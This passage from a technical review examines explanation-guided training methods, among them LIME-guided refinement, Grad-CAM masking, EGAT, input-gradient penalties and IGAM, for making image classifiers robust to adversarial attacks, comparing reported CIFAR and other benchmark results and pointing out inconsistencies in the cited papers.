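LIME is more useful in another quantity from the paper, alignment, which Wang and colleagues define as the cosine similarity between the gradient and the absolute LIME scores. They suggest that low alignment is a sign of vulnerability. If each pixel of the two-halves classifier takes the LIME score of its half, the alignment is about 0.20. Setting B's weights to zero, which makes the classifier robust, raises the alignment to 1. In this example, alignment reveals the weakness by measuring the mismatch between what contributes to the score and what the score is sensitive to.

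A robust network that recognises dark objects could get a low alignment value, because the gradient is negative wherever darkness counts as evidence, while LIME's absolute scores are never negative. Taking the absolute value of the gradient as well would fix this. The training algorithm does not use alignment, and the paper reports no measurements of it.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

In both papers, the "baseline" is a ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way, and the "refined" network is the one the loop produces. The numbers in the table are from Nayyem and colleagues, who trained for 30 epochs (passes through the training data).

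| Test | CIFAR-10, baseline | CIFAR-10, refined | CIFAR-100, baseline | CIFAR-100, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | about 87% | about 85% | about 61% | about 55% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 54.29% | 72.59% | 30.41% | 43.55% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 21.95% | 50.05% | 11.38% | 24.62% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 44.06% | 71.41% | 27.61% | 41.41% |
| PGD, ε = 0.03 | 2.81% | 39.15% | Not stated | 19.25% |

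The PGD result on CIFAR-10 is the most impressive. The refined network still classified 39.15% of the images correctly after an attack of 40 steps of 0.01 at ε = 0.03, so on that dataset the defence does not resist only one-step attacks. A harder test would add AutoAttack or an attack that uses only queries, in case the network's gradients had become less useful for finding adversarial images.

The refined network's clean accuracy was about 2 percentage points lower than the baseline's on CIFAR-10 and about 6 points lower on CIFAR-100, where the drop was about a tenth of the baseline's accuracy. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list improved robustness "without compromising clean accuracy" among their contributions. Their paper gives no clean accuracies for the two datasets.

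All the CIFAR-10 figures in the 2026 paper, and all its FGSM figures for CIFAR-100, match the 2024 paper to two decimal places. The later paper therefore seems to report the same runs, so it does not count as a replication. Its PGD figures for CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.01 differ from the 2024 paper's, and it does not explain why. It gives 23.06% for the baseline and 41.96% for the refined network, which raises the gain from 13.8 to 18.9 points, mostly because the baseline is lower than in the 2024 paper.

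No independent replication of either paper seems to have appeared by December 2026.

### Comparison with plain adversarial training

The baseline was trained without attacked images, so it was certain to do badly under attack. In *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), an ordinarily trained PreActResNet-18, a close relative of ResNet-18, scored 0.00% under 50 steps of PGD. It is more useful to compare against networks that had adversarial training but no explanations.

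Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, trained ResNet-18 with more than twenty adversarial training methods under the same conditions. Their perturbation budget was 8/255, slightly larger than the 0.03 used in the LIME papers. The table compares four of their CIFAR-10 results with those of the LIME-guided network.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
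|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-guided refinement | about 85% | 39.15%, 40 steps | Not reported |
| FGSM | 69.17% | 42.49%, 50 steps | 37.28% |
| FGSM from a random starting point | 77.66% | 48.27%, 50 steps | 43.09% |
| PGD | 85.35% | 46.31%, 50 steps | 44.33% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 54.17%, 50 steps | 50.49% |

A network trained with plain PGD had about the same clean accuracy as the LIME-guided network and was 7 points more accurate under a slightly stronger attack. Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the network's weights during training, raised accuracy under attack by another 8 points but lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

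Other recent results are mostly consistent with this. In *Robust Alignment* (2026), a PGD-trained ResNet-18 scored 82.92% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 50.34% under 100 steps of PGD. On CIFAR-100 it scored 56.56% and 28.71%, compared with about 55% and 19.25% for LIME-guided refinement. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that one-step training from a random starting point on CIFAR-100 gave 51.67% clean accuracy, lower than the LIME-guided network's, but 21.75% under 50 steps of PGD.

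Training details matter greatly, however. The PGD-trained PreActResNet-18 in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training* scored only 73.87% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 36.09% under PGD, worse than the LIME-guided network on both. Comparing papers therefore cannot prove that LIME made the network less robust, but it does show that adversarial training alone can produce robustness comparable to what Nayyem and colleagues report.

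Much larger networks do far better. In April 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a very wide network trained partly on 300 million synthetic images, had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The CIFAR-100 leader had 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% under AutoAttack. A ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 list, which used no extra data and is a fairer comparison for the LIME papers, had 85.71% and 52.48%. According to *VanillaBench*, the CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard date from 2018 to 2024, so the leaders may not represent the newest methods.

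### When FGSM training fails

Mądry and colleagues found that, at large perturbation budgets, training on FGSM images can leave a network with no resistance to PGD. Researchers call a sudden loss of this resistance catastrophic overfitting. The network still resists FGSM, so nothing in the training loop reveals the failure. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, and its accuracy under ten steps of PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch.

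Saving the weights every 100 batches showed that the collapse happened between two consecutive saves. Accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The average cosine between the directions of the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so FGSM no longer changed images in the direction that would fool the network. A running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

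The LIME-guided network had 39.15% accuracy under PGD, so it avoided catastrophic overfitting on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Its gradient penalty may have helped, since several methods for preventing this failure also constrain gradients. If so, the benefit came from the training method, though not necessarily from LIME.

The results on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur or simulated weather, are less reassuring. For foggy images, Wang and colleagues report these accuracies for the refined network:

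| Attack on foggy images | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 57.69% | 57.08% | 57.48% |
| PGD | 34.31% | 7.42% | 2.01% |

Tripling the budget made almost no difference to FGSM but made PGD almost completely successful. This is the pattern Pan describes after a collapse. The other eleven corruptions in the table show it less clearly, with PGD accuracies between 53.06% and 71.91% at ε = 0.03.

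### Discrepancies in the corrupted-image results

Nayyem and colleagues report that the refined network classified corrupted images with about 70% accuracy without an attack. They report higher accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01, with 90.72% for images with altered brightness and 89.32% for images with speckle noise. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a working attack should not raise accuracy by twenty points. The two sets of figures probably come from different networks or different images, unless one set is wrong.

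The corrupted images also seem easier to classify than the originals. In Wang and colleagues' table, the refined network averages 60.44% accuracy on corrupted images under PGD at ε = 0.03, but reaches only 39.15% on CIFAR-10 under the same attack. Training a separate network for each kind of corruption could explain both this gap and the isolated collapse on fog, but neither paper describes doing this.

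The two papers also report conflicting results here. For speckle noise under PGD at ε = 0.01, the baseline scores 41.52% in the 2024 paper and 67.96% in the 2026 paper. The refined network scores between 64% and 71% for every corruption at ε = 0.03 in the earlier paper, but 53.06% for Gaussian blur, 56.66% for frost and 2.01% for fog in the later one. The later table covers 12 of the 19 corruption types in CIFAR-10-C.

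Smaller errors in the 2024 paper add to the uncertainty. A caption describes the refined network as more accurate than the baseline throughout training, but the text and the final clean accuracies show the opposite. The paper also describes using LIME maps of test images to choose what to change in training, although test images should play no part in training. The flags do not use the test labels, so the effect may be small. The 2026 algorithm uses the training data instead.

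### How much LIME contributed

The method's premise is reasonable. Wang and colleagues argue that a network that relies on stable, recognisable features is harder to manipulate, and that robust networks give better explanations. They cite Ross and Doshi-Velez, who made networks more robust by penalising their input gradients. The comparisons in the previous section also showed that the gradient maps of adversarially trained networks fall more on the object. Penalising only selected pixels could, in principle, preserve more clean accuracy than penalising all of them. Nayyem and colleagues present their method as a complement to existing defences, so it could be useful without beating PGD training on its own.

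But the refined network differs from the baseline in its masked images, gradient penalty and FGSM training. LIME influences the first two, and gradients also help to choose the flagged features. Wang and colleagues write that ablation studies, which remove one component at a time, support their approach, but the paper contains no ablation results. LIME may therefore have produced much of the gain, contributed nothing, or even caused a loss that FGSM training outweighed.

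Four control networks would help to separate the causes:

- one with FGSM training alone;
- one with FGSM training and a gradient penalty on every pixel;
- one with the full method, but with the same number of flagged features chosen at random;
- one with the full method, but with gradients alone choosing the features.

If LIME finds something useful, the full method should beat all four at similar clean accuracy. Each version would need several training runs, because Pan and Yao found that accuracy under attack varied by about 5 percentage points between runs of one-step training from a random starting point.

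The random control is especially important because even random masking can help a network generalise. *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026) includes such a control for text classifiers. On its hardest test, the performance gap on unfamiliar text was 0.244 with attribution-guided masking and 0.261 with random masking. The standard deviations were 0.015 and 0.020, about as large as the difference. On easier tests with film, product and hotel reviews, all the versions did about equally well. These tests did not involve adversarial attacks, but they show how little the attributions can contribute.

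Explanation guidance can even reduce robustness. In *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, removing the guidance sometimes raised adversarial accuracy. Wang's group has also published a Grad-CAM-guided version of its own method.

The collapse that Pan recorded could be used to test LIME without retraining the network. The weights saved just before and just after the collapse are only 100 batches apart, but one version is far more fragile than the other. If LIME maps of clean images barely changed between them, the maps would be a poor guide to fragility. If they changed much more than they do over 100 batches of stable training, they would reflect something related to the loss of robustness. Comparing the instability scores as well would show whether repeated LIME runs reveal changes that a single map misses.

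### Other training loops

Earlier researchers used LIME to guide training but let people decide which features were spurious. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) describes CAIPI, a method that shows a user the network's prediction and a LIME explanation. The user corrects the label if necessary and marks any features that should not have mattered. CAIPI then adds altered copies of the example to the training data.

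The user would correct the label of the fish that a network labelled "rabbit" because of the grass, and mark the grass. CAIPI would then add copies of the image with the grass replaced, all labelled "fish". *Increasing Performance And Sample Efficiency With Model-agnostic Interactive Feature Attributions* (2023) explains that the replacement can be random, fixed or taken from another training example, and that CAIPI works with any explanation method. Because CAIPI changes only the training data, it also works with any classifier the user can retrain, and needs no gradients for the correction.

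*LIMEADE* (2020) turns a user's advice into new training examples. Suppose a classifier mistakes a skier for a skateboarder, and LIME highlights the helmet. The user marks the skis and poles as evidence against skateboarding, but not the helmet, since skateboarders wear helmets too. LIMEADE finds unlabelled images with superpixels similar to the skis and poles, adds them as examples of "not skateboarding", and retrains the classifier.

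Both methods avoid the main weakness of the attribution test in the LIME-guided papers, because a person can tell a cat's face from the grass behind it. But people can mark only what they can see and recognise. They would not notice a faint checkerboard spread over the whole picture, and LIME would not single it out. These methods therefore work better against visible spurious features than against the fragile patterns behind adversarial attacks.

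*Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (2025) automates the correction by using attributions to create altered training images. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, its method raised accuracy from 89.50% to 92.74% on clean images and from 72.76% to 76.72% on images with Gaussian noise. Noise still lowered the improved network's accuracy by 16.0 percentage points, compared with 16.7 before, so most of the gain on noisy images came from better accuracy overall. Random noise is also a much weaker test of robustness than an adversarial attack.

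## Training guided by white-box explanations

The LIME-guided papers combined explanations with adversarial training, so their results do not show how much the explanations contributed. Some studies of white-box explanations tested the two separately. Masking the regions highlighted by a heat map made networks barely more robust, while methods that train on the input gradient improved robustness more. Guiding training by region works better against spurious backgrounds than against adversarial attacks, because a person can mark the background in an image.

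### Grad-CAM masks without adversarial training

The group behind the LIME-guided papers has also tried masking without attacked training images. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability-Driven Defense*, trained a network with six convolutional layers in the ordinary way for 200 epochs. They then masked the training images with the help of Grad-CAM and retrained the network on them for 100 epochs. They compared three masks:

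- The binary mask keeps the pixels where a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM value is more than 0.8 times the image's average, and blacks out the rest.
- The blurred mask keeps the important regions sharp and replaces the rest with a blurred copy of the image.
- The difference mask darkens regions that matter more to the six-layer network than to the ResNet-50.

The difference mask implements the comparison with a reference network that the LIME-guided papers described but left out of their algorithm. Suppose Grad-CAM gives a patch of grass a score of 0.9 for the six-layer network and 0.3 for the ResNet-50. If 0.6 is the largest difference in the image, the method rescales it to 1 and blacks out the grass. Because of this rescaling, some part of the image goes black even when the two maps nearly agree.

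On CIFAR-10, the difference mask had these effects:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Difference mask |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 28.26% | 30.37% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 7.34% | 8.51% |
| FGSM, ε = 0.10 | 9.56% | 10.66% |
| PGD, ε = 0.01 | 8.91% | 8.26% |
| PGD, ε = 0.02 to 0.10 | 0% | 0% |

The gains under FGSM are one or two percentage points, and PGD still fools the network on every image from ε = 0.02 upwards. Wang, Uddin and colleagues write that the mask helps against weak PGD attacks, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly under PGD at the smallest budget. FGSM is a poor test at large budgets. The ordinary network's accuracy rose from 7.06% at ε = 0.04 to 9.56% at ε = 0.10, although an attacker with the larger budget could have used the smaller change. The binary mask improved accuracy under FGSM at every budget, but under PGD only at ε = 0.01 and 0.02.

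Under PGD, the network retrained with the blurred mask was about as accurate as guessing, which yields 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, it kept between 9.31% and 10.46% accuracy at every budget from 0.01 to 0.10, while the ordinary network dropped to zero. On CIFAR-100, it kept between 0.74% and 1.20%. These figures also stay flat over a tenfold increase in budget, whereas a real defence weakens as the budget grows. A network that gave every attacked image the same label would produce this pattern, and no attack could lower its score further. The cause could be the network's outputs collapsing on attacked images or a fault in the evaluation.

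The paper is also inconsistent about which images the researchers masked. One passage describes masks on both the training and test images, but another mentions only the training images. If the defence needs masked test images, its user must run Grad-CAM on every incoming image, including attacked images, for which the attack may have distorted the heat map.

These results suggest that masking contributed little to the LIME-guided gains, and that FGSM training and the gradient penalty produced most of them. But the two sets of experiments are not directly comparable. Under PGD at ε = 0.01, the ordinary six-layer network kept about 9% accuracy, while the ordinary ResNet-18 in the LIME-guided work kept 44%. Masking might help one network more than the other, and LIME might choose better regions than Grad-CAM. Retraining the same ResNet-18 with LIME masks alone would show how much masking contributed.

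### Explanations inside adversarial training

A heat map can also be part of the training loss instead of a guide to masking. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* proposes a method of this kind, EGAT, which minimises the sum of four losses:

loss = L(classification) + 0.5 · L(adversarial) + L(alignment) + L(regulariser)

The first is the usual loss on clean images. The adversarial loss compares each image x with a copy x′ attacked by PGD:

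L(adversarial) = KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′)) + 0.2 · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖₂

The KL term measures how far the attack shifts the predicted probabilities. Φ is the Grad-CAM map, so the second term penalises the attack's effect on the explanation. The alignment loss pulls the clean image's map towards a target that marks the regions the network should rely on. The regulariser blends pairs of images from the same class. It trains the network to label the blended image correctly, to give it a map that matches the same blend of the two original maps, and to keep all maps sparse.

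Many earlier methods used hand-drawn targets for alignment. EGAT avoids the drawing by using a greyscale copy of the image, on the grounds that contrast often follows the outlines of objects. But bright regions aren't necessarily relevant, and for an image of a black bear on snow, training with this target pushes the network to focus on the snow.

The experiments used ResNet-50 networks pretrained on ImageNet and two collections of photographs. VLCS has about 25,000 images in five classes, drawn from four older datasets. Terra Incognita has about 11,000 wildlife photographs in ten classes, taken by cameras at four locations. The main tests used ten steps of PGD at ε = 0.02. The next table shows adversarial accuracy with one loss or the other removed:

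| Dataset or location | Ordinary training | Without the adversarial loss | Without the alignment loss | Full EGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LabelMe | 4.24% | 11.32% | 55.66% | 55.66% |
| SUN09 | 7.04% | 7.42% | 55.23% | 52.19% |
| VOC2007 | 12.96% | 17.22% | 47.59% | 45.18% |
| Location 38 | 9.82% | 36.22% | 54.33% | 54.52% |
| Location 43 | 16.37% | 18.89% | 49.60% | 48.34% |
| Location 46 | 3.61% | 4.35% | 42.82% | 42.40% |
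| Location 100 | 12.13% | 26.64% | 62.40% | 55.27% |
| Average of these seven | 9.5% | 17.4% | 52.5% | 50.5% |

On the remaining dataset, Caltech101, alignment raised adversarial accuracy from 97.34% to 98.23%. Networks trained without alignment therefore did as well or better in six of the eight cases. Some of the gaps are too small to mean much, but the seven-point loss at Location 100 is harder to dismiss. Removing the adversarial loss reduced robustness far more. Networks trained without that loss were still more robust than ordinarily trained ones, particularly at Location 38, although the regulariser may account for some of the difference.

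The version without alignment still uses explanations, because it keeps the Grad-CAM term in the adversarial loss and the regulariser also acts on the maps. The comparison therefore shows only that the greyscale target did not help on average. The paper does not compare against plain PGD training, which would be the natural way to measure what the other explanation terms add.

Two of the rival methods, IGN and SGDrop, also use explanations in training and were tested under the same attack. IGN penalises changes in the Integrated Gradients map when the image changes slightly. Its adversarial accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training in six of the eight cases. SGDrop hides the features ranked highest in the network's own saliency map, so that the network learns to use others. It did worse than ordinary training in four cases, and at Location 100 its adversarial accuracy was only 0.52%.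 Training for stable maps and saliency-guided masking are therefore unreliable defences on larger networks too.

EGAT also comes with a theoretical argument that stable explanations limit how far a network's output can change. Suppose that two images show the same object on backgrounds that differ by a distance Δ. If g is the size of the gradient with respect to the background, and κ limits how quickly the gradient can change, then:

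change in output ≤ g · Δ + (κ/2) · Δ²

The inequality is sound, but the argument assumes that the explanation is the input gradient, whereas EGAT stabilises Grad-CAM maps. Grad-CAM maps are much coarser and can stay the same while the input gradient changes a lot, so the bound does not explain the measured robustness.

The alignment loss also had mixed effects on the explanations. The paper measures comprehensiveness, the fall in the class probability after removing the highlighted region, and sufficiency, the fall after removing everything else. A good map has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency score. Alignment improved comprehensiveness in only four of the eight cases and sufficiency in two. At Location 46, for example, removing the highlighted region lowered the class probability more after alignment (comprehensiveness rose from 37.73 to 58.44), but so did keeping only that region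 (the sufficiency score worsened from 33.12 to 52.12).

Replacing Grad-CAM with another explainer changed the results on unfamiliar clean images. For networks trained on Caltech101, these were the accuracies on the other three datasets:

| Explainer or target | LabelMe | SUN09 | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, greyscale target | 38.15% | 39.04% | 46.59% |
| SmoothGrad, greyscale target | 40.51% | 44.50% | 50.20% |
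| Integrated Gradients, greyscale target | 35.79% | 42.44% | 50.94% |
| Grad-CAM, human-labelled target | 40.19% | 45.44% | 56.80% |

SmoothGrad and targets drawn by people both beat Grad-CAM on all three, so the choice of explainer and target matters when the scenery changes. The comparison used only clean images, so it does not show which explainer helps against attacks.

### Turning an explanation into a loss

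Training computes how each weight affects the loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An explanation can therefore serve as a loss only if the trainer can compute how each weight affects the explanation. For the input gradient and Grad-CAM, a second round of backpropagation computes this. For this reason, *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) compares only differentiable attribution methods.

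LIME is harder to use in this way, though not because its formula is complicated. If the masks stay fixed and the surrogate may use every superpixel, each coefficient is a fixed weighted sum of the classifier's scores. For the five queries on the cat photograph used earlier, the coefficient of the face is:

(5 · 0.90 − 7 · 0.20 + 2 · 0.70 + 2 · 0.80 − 2 · 0.08) / 9 = 0.66

Someone who has the weights could backpropagate through the model's score for each of LIME's perturbed images. At LIME's default settings, this would take 1,000 forward and backward passes for every training image at every update. If the explanation is limited to ten superpixels, a tiny change in the weights can also replace one superpixel with another and make the coefficients jump. Someone who can only query the model cannot calculate the derivatives, because its outputs alone are not enough to determine how they depend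 on the weights.

The LIME-guided papers avoided backpropagating through LIME by using it only to select features and then penalising the gradient at those features. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* suggests training a second, differentiable network to imitate an explainer that does not allow backpropagation. The loss would then use the second network's explanations, which might stop matching the real explainer's as the classifier changes.

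### Penalising the input gradient

The simplest gradient-based method does not choose regions. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, added a penalty on the input gradient at every pixel:

loss = H + λ · Σ over pixels (∂H/∂xᵢ)²

H is the ordinary classification loss, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When the gradients are smaller, an attacker's small changes to the image tend to raise the loss less. Drucker and Le Cun introduced the idea in 1992 as "double backpropagation".

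In the two-halves classifier from the theory section, a penalty on the score's gradient shrinks all the weights by the same proportion at each training step. The classification loss pushes the weights in half A back up because they help classify the image, but it does not restore the alternating pattern in half B, which adds nothing to the score. The penalty can therefore remove the fragile pattern without a map to locate it.

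Ross and Doshi-Velez tested small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, house numbers and letters in many typefaces. They attacked each network with FGSM images made against that network and against the others. Gradient-regularised networks resisted the transferred images well. Adversarially trained networks sometimes did slightly better up to ε = 0.3, the budget used in their training, but gradient-regularised networks generally did better at larger values. On the house numbers, combining both defences gave the best results under most attacks. The gradient penalty slightly more than doubled the training time per batch, while adversarial training nearly tripled it.

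Attackers with direct access had more success, and Ross and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that the regularised networks seem vulnerable to them. The researchers chose λ by measuring accuracy on transferred attacks, so they tuned the method for the kind of attack it resisted best.

A small study with 11 participants found that attacks on the regularised networks were more visible to people. It used an attack that changes pixels, without a tight limit, until the network gives the wrong answer. Of the altered digits that fooled a regularised network, 16.4% also looked most like the wrong digit to the participants, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary network. For house numbers and a different attack, the figures were 46.3% for the regularised network and 40.0% for the ordinary one. The attacker apparently had to redraw part of the digit more often when the network was regularised. The differences the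 researchers tested were not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07 and 0.08).

The penalty controls the gradient only at the training image. Suppose the loss stays flat when a pixel changes by up to 0.005, then rises with a slope of 10. The gradient at the image is zero, so the penalty is zero and FGSM does not change the pixel. An attacker who starts from a random nearby point can find the slope and raise the loss by 0.25 within a budget of 0.03. A network with many such flat spots looks robust under FGSM but fails under a better attack.

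Ross and Doshi-Velez observed a related failure in defensive distillation, a defence that trains a network on the softened probabilities of an earlier network. The gradients of the distilled networks had almost vanished, so on two of the three datasets FGSM usually returned the original image. But adversarial images made for other networks easily fooled the distilled ones.

The gradient penalty has had uneven results in later evaluations. The EGAT experiments included it as a rival method and attacked each network directly with PGD at ε = 0.02. The penalty raised adversarial accuracy from 38.51% to 71.68% on Caltech101 and from 9.82% to 41.93% at Location 38. But it did worse than ordinary training in three of the eight cases, including Location 100, where adversarial accuracy fell from 12.13% to 2.90%. At Location 46, clean accuracy fell from 79.06% to 45.57%, so the penalty may have been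 too strong there.

*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports a more favourable result for newer networks. On ImageNet, a gradient penalty on clean images alone reached 52% adversarial accuracy, compared with 56% for adversarial training with three-step PGD, and used 60% as much computation. The penalty worked well on vision transformers but depended heavily on their smooth activation functions (the operations applied to each neuron's total input). A network with the common activation function ReLU consists of linear pieces, so a small gradient on one piece may be a poor guide to the gradient on the next.

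The same paper reports that robustness also improved considerably when training concentrated the gradients on the edges in an image, without explicitly limiting the size of the gradients. This is evidence that explanations can guide training towards robustness, because the training controlled where the network was sensitive. However, the explanation was the input gradient, and edges are much finer than superpixels.

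### Copying a robust network's gradients

An adversarially trained network can also act as a teacher. Chan, Tay and Ong (2019), in *What it Thinks is Important is Important*, trained a student network so that its input gradients resembled those of a robust teacher. The method, called IGAM, has three main steps:

1. Retrain only the teacher's last layer on the student's task, so that the rest of the teacher keeps its robust features.
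2. Compute the teacher's and the student's input gradients for the same clean image.
3. Train the student to classify the image correctly and to produce gradients that a third network, the discriminator, cannot tell apart from the teacher's.

The loss also includes the squared difference between the two gradients. The student never trains on attacked images, but the teacher did, so the method transfers the results of adversarial training instead of replacing it.

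The main CIFAR-10 experiments used wide residual networks and a budget of 8/255. One teacher had learned to classify Tiny-ImageNet photographs. Chan and colleagues tried several ways of adapting the small CIFAR-10 images to its larger input:

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| IGAM, images enlarged by interpolation | 88.7% | 54.0% | 47.6% | 45.1% | 43.0% |
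| IGAM, images enlarged by a learned filter | 93.2% | 65.0% | 44.5% | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Adversarial training with 7-step PGD | 87.25% | 56.22% | 47.3% | 45.9% | 45.3% |

The student in the second row came within about two points of the adversarially trained network and was slightly more accurate on clean images. Its gradients must therefore have carried much of the information that makes the teacher robust. This is better evidence than the fact that robust networks' gradient maps resemble the objects in the pictures, because the researchers changed the student's gradients and then measured its robustness.

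The student in the third row had the highest accuracy under FGSM, but lost nearly three quarters of that accuracy under 100 steps of PGD. Another student, whose teacher was trained on handwritten digits, had an accuracy of 56.9% under ten steps and 43.5% under twenty. Twenty steps was the longest attack reported for this student, so a longer one might have lowered its accuracy further.

The discriminator contributed more to robustness than the squared difference between the gradients did. On CIFAR-100, the student reached 21.7% accuracy under PGD with both terms, 16.0% without the squared difference and 3.9% without the discriminator, so matching individual pixel values was apparently not enough. A LIME map would be a much poorer target because it has only one coefficient per superpixel.

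Chan and colleagues ran their tests shortly before AutoAttack appeared. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack and used it to retest published defences. The five most robust CIFAR-10 networks on its list for an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 had accuracies 0.09 to 3.92 points lower than the original papers had reported. One of AutoAttack's four attacks, Square, uses only class scores, so uninformative gradients alone cannot stop it. Square would be a valuable test for any method that trains the gradients directly, since that training could make them less useful to an attacker without removing the network's weakness.

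### Guidance against spurious backgrounds

Gradient penalties can also vary by image region. In *Improving the trustworthiness of image classification models by utilizing bounding-box annotations*, KC and Zhang (2021) set separate gradient penalties inside and outside a box around the object. If the two penalties are equal, this is the method of Ross and Doshi-Velez. Penalising only the outside gives an earlier method called "right for the right reasons", which aims to stop a network from using irrelevant features.

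On 11,788 photographs of birds, unequal penalties gave higher accuracy under FGSM than equal ones, particularly at large attack budgets. But KC and Zhang did not test stronger attacks, and they chose separate penalty strengths for each budget. Their curve therefore combines the best results of several networks, while a real defender must choose one network before knowing the attack. Suppressing the background also leaves any fragile patterns in the bird's feathers unchanged.

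The case for guidance by region is stronger when the background is the problem. In the artificial dataset Waterbirds-100, every land bird in the training set appears on land and every waterbird on water, but half of each kind appear on the other background in the test set. Rao and colleagues supplied boxes for just 1% of the training images and rewarded positive attribution that fell inside them. They used B-cos networks, which produce attribution maps as part of their calculation.

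| Training | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 43.4% | 68.7% |
| Guidance that rewards the share of attribution inside the box | 56.1% | 71.2% |
| Guidance that rewards attribution spread evenly over the box | 51.1% | 69.5% |

The researchers then trained the network to classify the background instead of the bird. They rewarded attribution outside the box, and accuracy on the hardest group rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. An attribution map can show that a network uses the background, but a person has to decide whether the network should, because the same background is spurious for classifying birds and essential for classifying backgrounds.

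Such guidance does not need to be precise. On ordinary photographs, bounding boxes on 25 training images were enough to raise the share of attribution on the object by up to 23 percentage points. Making the boxes 50% larger hardly affected the best version of the method. Superpixels could be accurate enough to guide training, although Rao and colleagues did not test a black-box explainer.

Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, removed the explainer from the training loop. A person marks the irrelevant region, and a version of PGD then attacks that region only:

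loss = L(x) + α · max over allowed δ of L(x + m ⊙ δ)

The mask m is 1 in the irrelevant region and 0 elsewhere, so the multiplication ⊙ confines the perturbation δ to that region. The network learns to give the same answer whatever happens there within the budget. The researchers compared this with a gradient penalty on the same region, using the accuracy on the worst-classified group of images:

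| Training | Plant leaves | Skin lesions | Digits beside a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.8% | 55.9% | 10.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 68.2% | 60.2% | 46.2% |
| PGD in the marked region | 78.5% | 64.4% | 51.4% |
| Both | 76.7% | 67.5% | 95.8% |

In the leaf photographs, ordinary networks used the nutrient solution behind the leaf to decide whether the plant was diseased. In the skin photographs, they relied on coloured patches that appeared only beside harmless lesions. In the digit images, the decoy was a coloured area that indicated the digit's label during training but was misleading in the test.

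The gradient penalty worked less well alone because a zero gradient at each training image does not stop the network's output from changing between those images. Heo and colleagues give a two-dimensional example where the second coordinate is irrelevant. The penalty made the decision boundary vertical near every training point, as it should be, but the boundary still curved in between. Straightening it required smoothing the network as a whole, which can also weaken its use of relevant features.

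Attacking the region is less effective when the region contains many pixels, because the attack may miss combinations that the network can still exploit. The two methods have opposite weaknesses, which explains why they worked so well together on the decoy digits, where half of the image was irrelevant and every pixel in that half revealed the label.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, combined the two ideas in a single term. Their method, R4, searches for the small change to the irrelevant region that makes the gradient there largest, and penalises the gradient at that point:

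penalty = max over ‖ξ‖ < ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖₂

If this maximum is δ, changing the marked features by a total distance of up to ε can change the output by at most δ · ε. A penalty at the image alone gives no such guarantee. Finding the exact maximum is intractable for deep networks, so the researchers approximate it by random sampling, by a gradient-based search, or by computing an upper bound. They report about 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods and an average gain of 6 percentage points in accuracy. They also report that marking the irrelevant features in 20% of the training images could be enough.

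Masking a whole region suits these backgrounds and patches because the network should ignore everything in them. But an adversarial perturbation can exploit a pattern in the same pixels as legitimate evidence, and in that case a mask can't remove the pattern without also removing the evidence. Heo and colleagues' networks learned to withstand changes to the marked background, but their training included no attacks on the leaf or the lesion itself.

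## Explaining vision models that can only be queried

A company that sorts photographs with a cloud service, a hospital that reads scans with a vendor's classifier, or a tester working for a regulator can send images to the model and read its answers. They cannot compute a gradient directly, see the training images or change the weights. They can still measure how fragile the model is and often find where it is sensitive, but they have more trouble identifying the pattern responsible.

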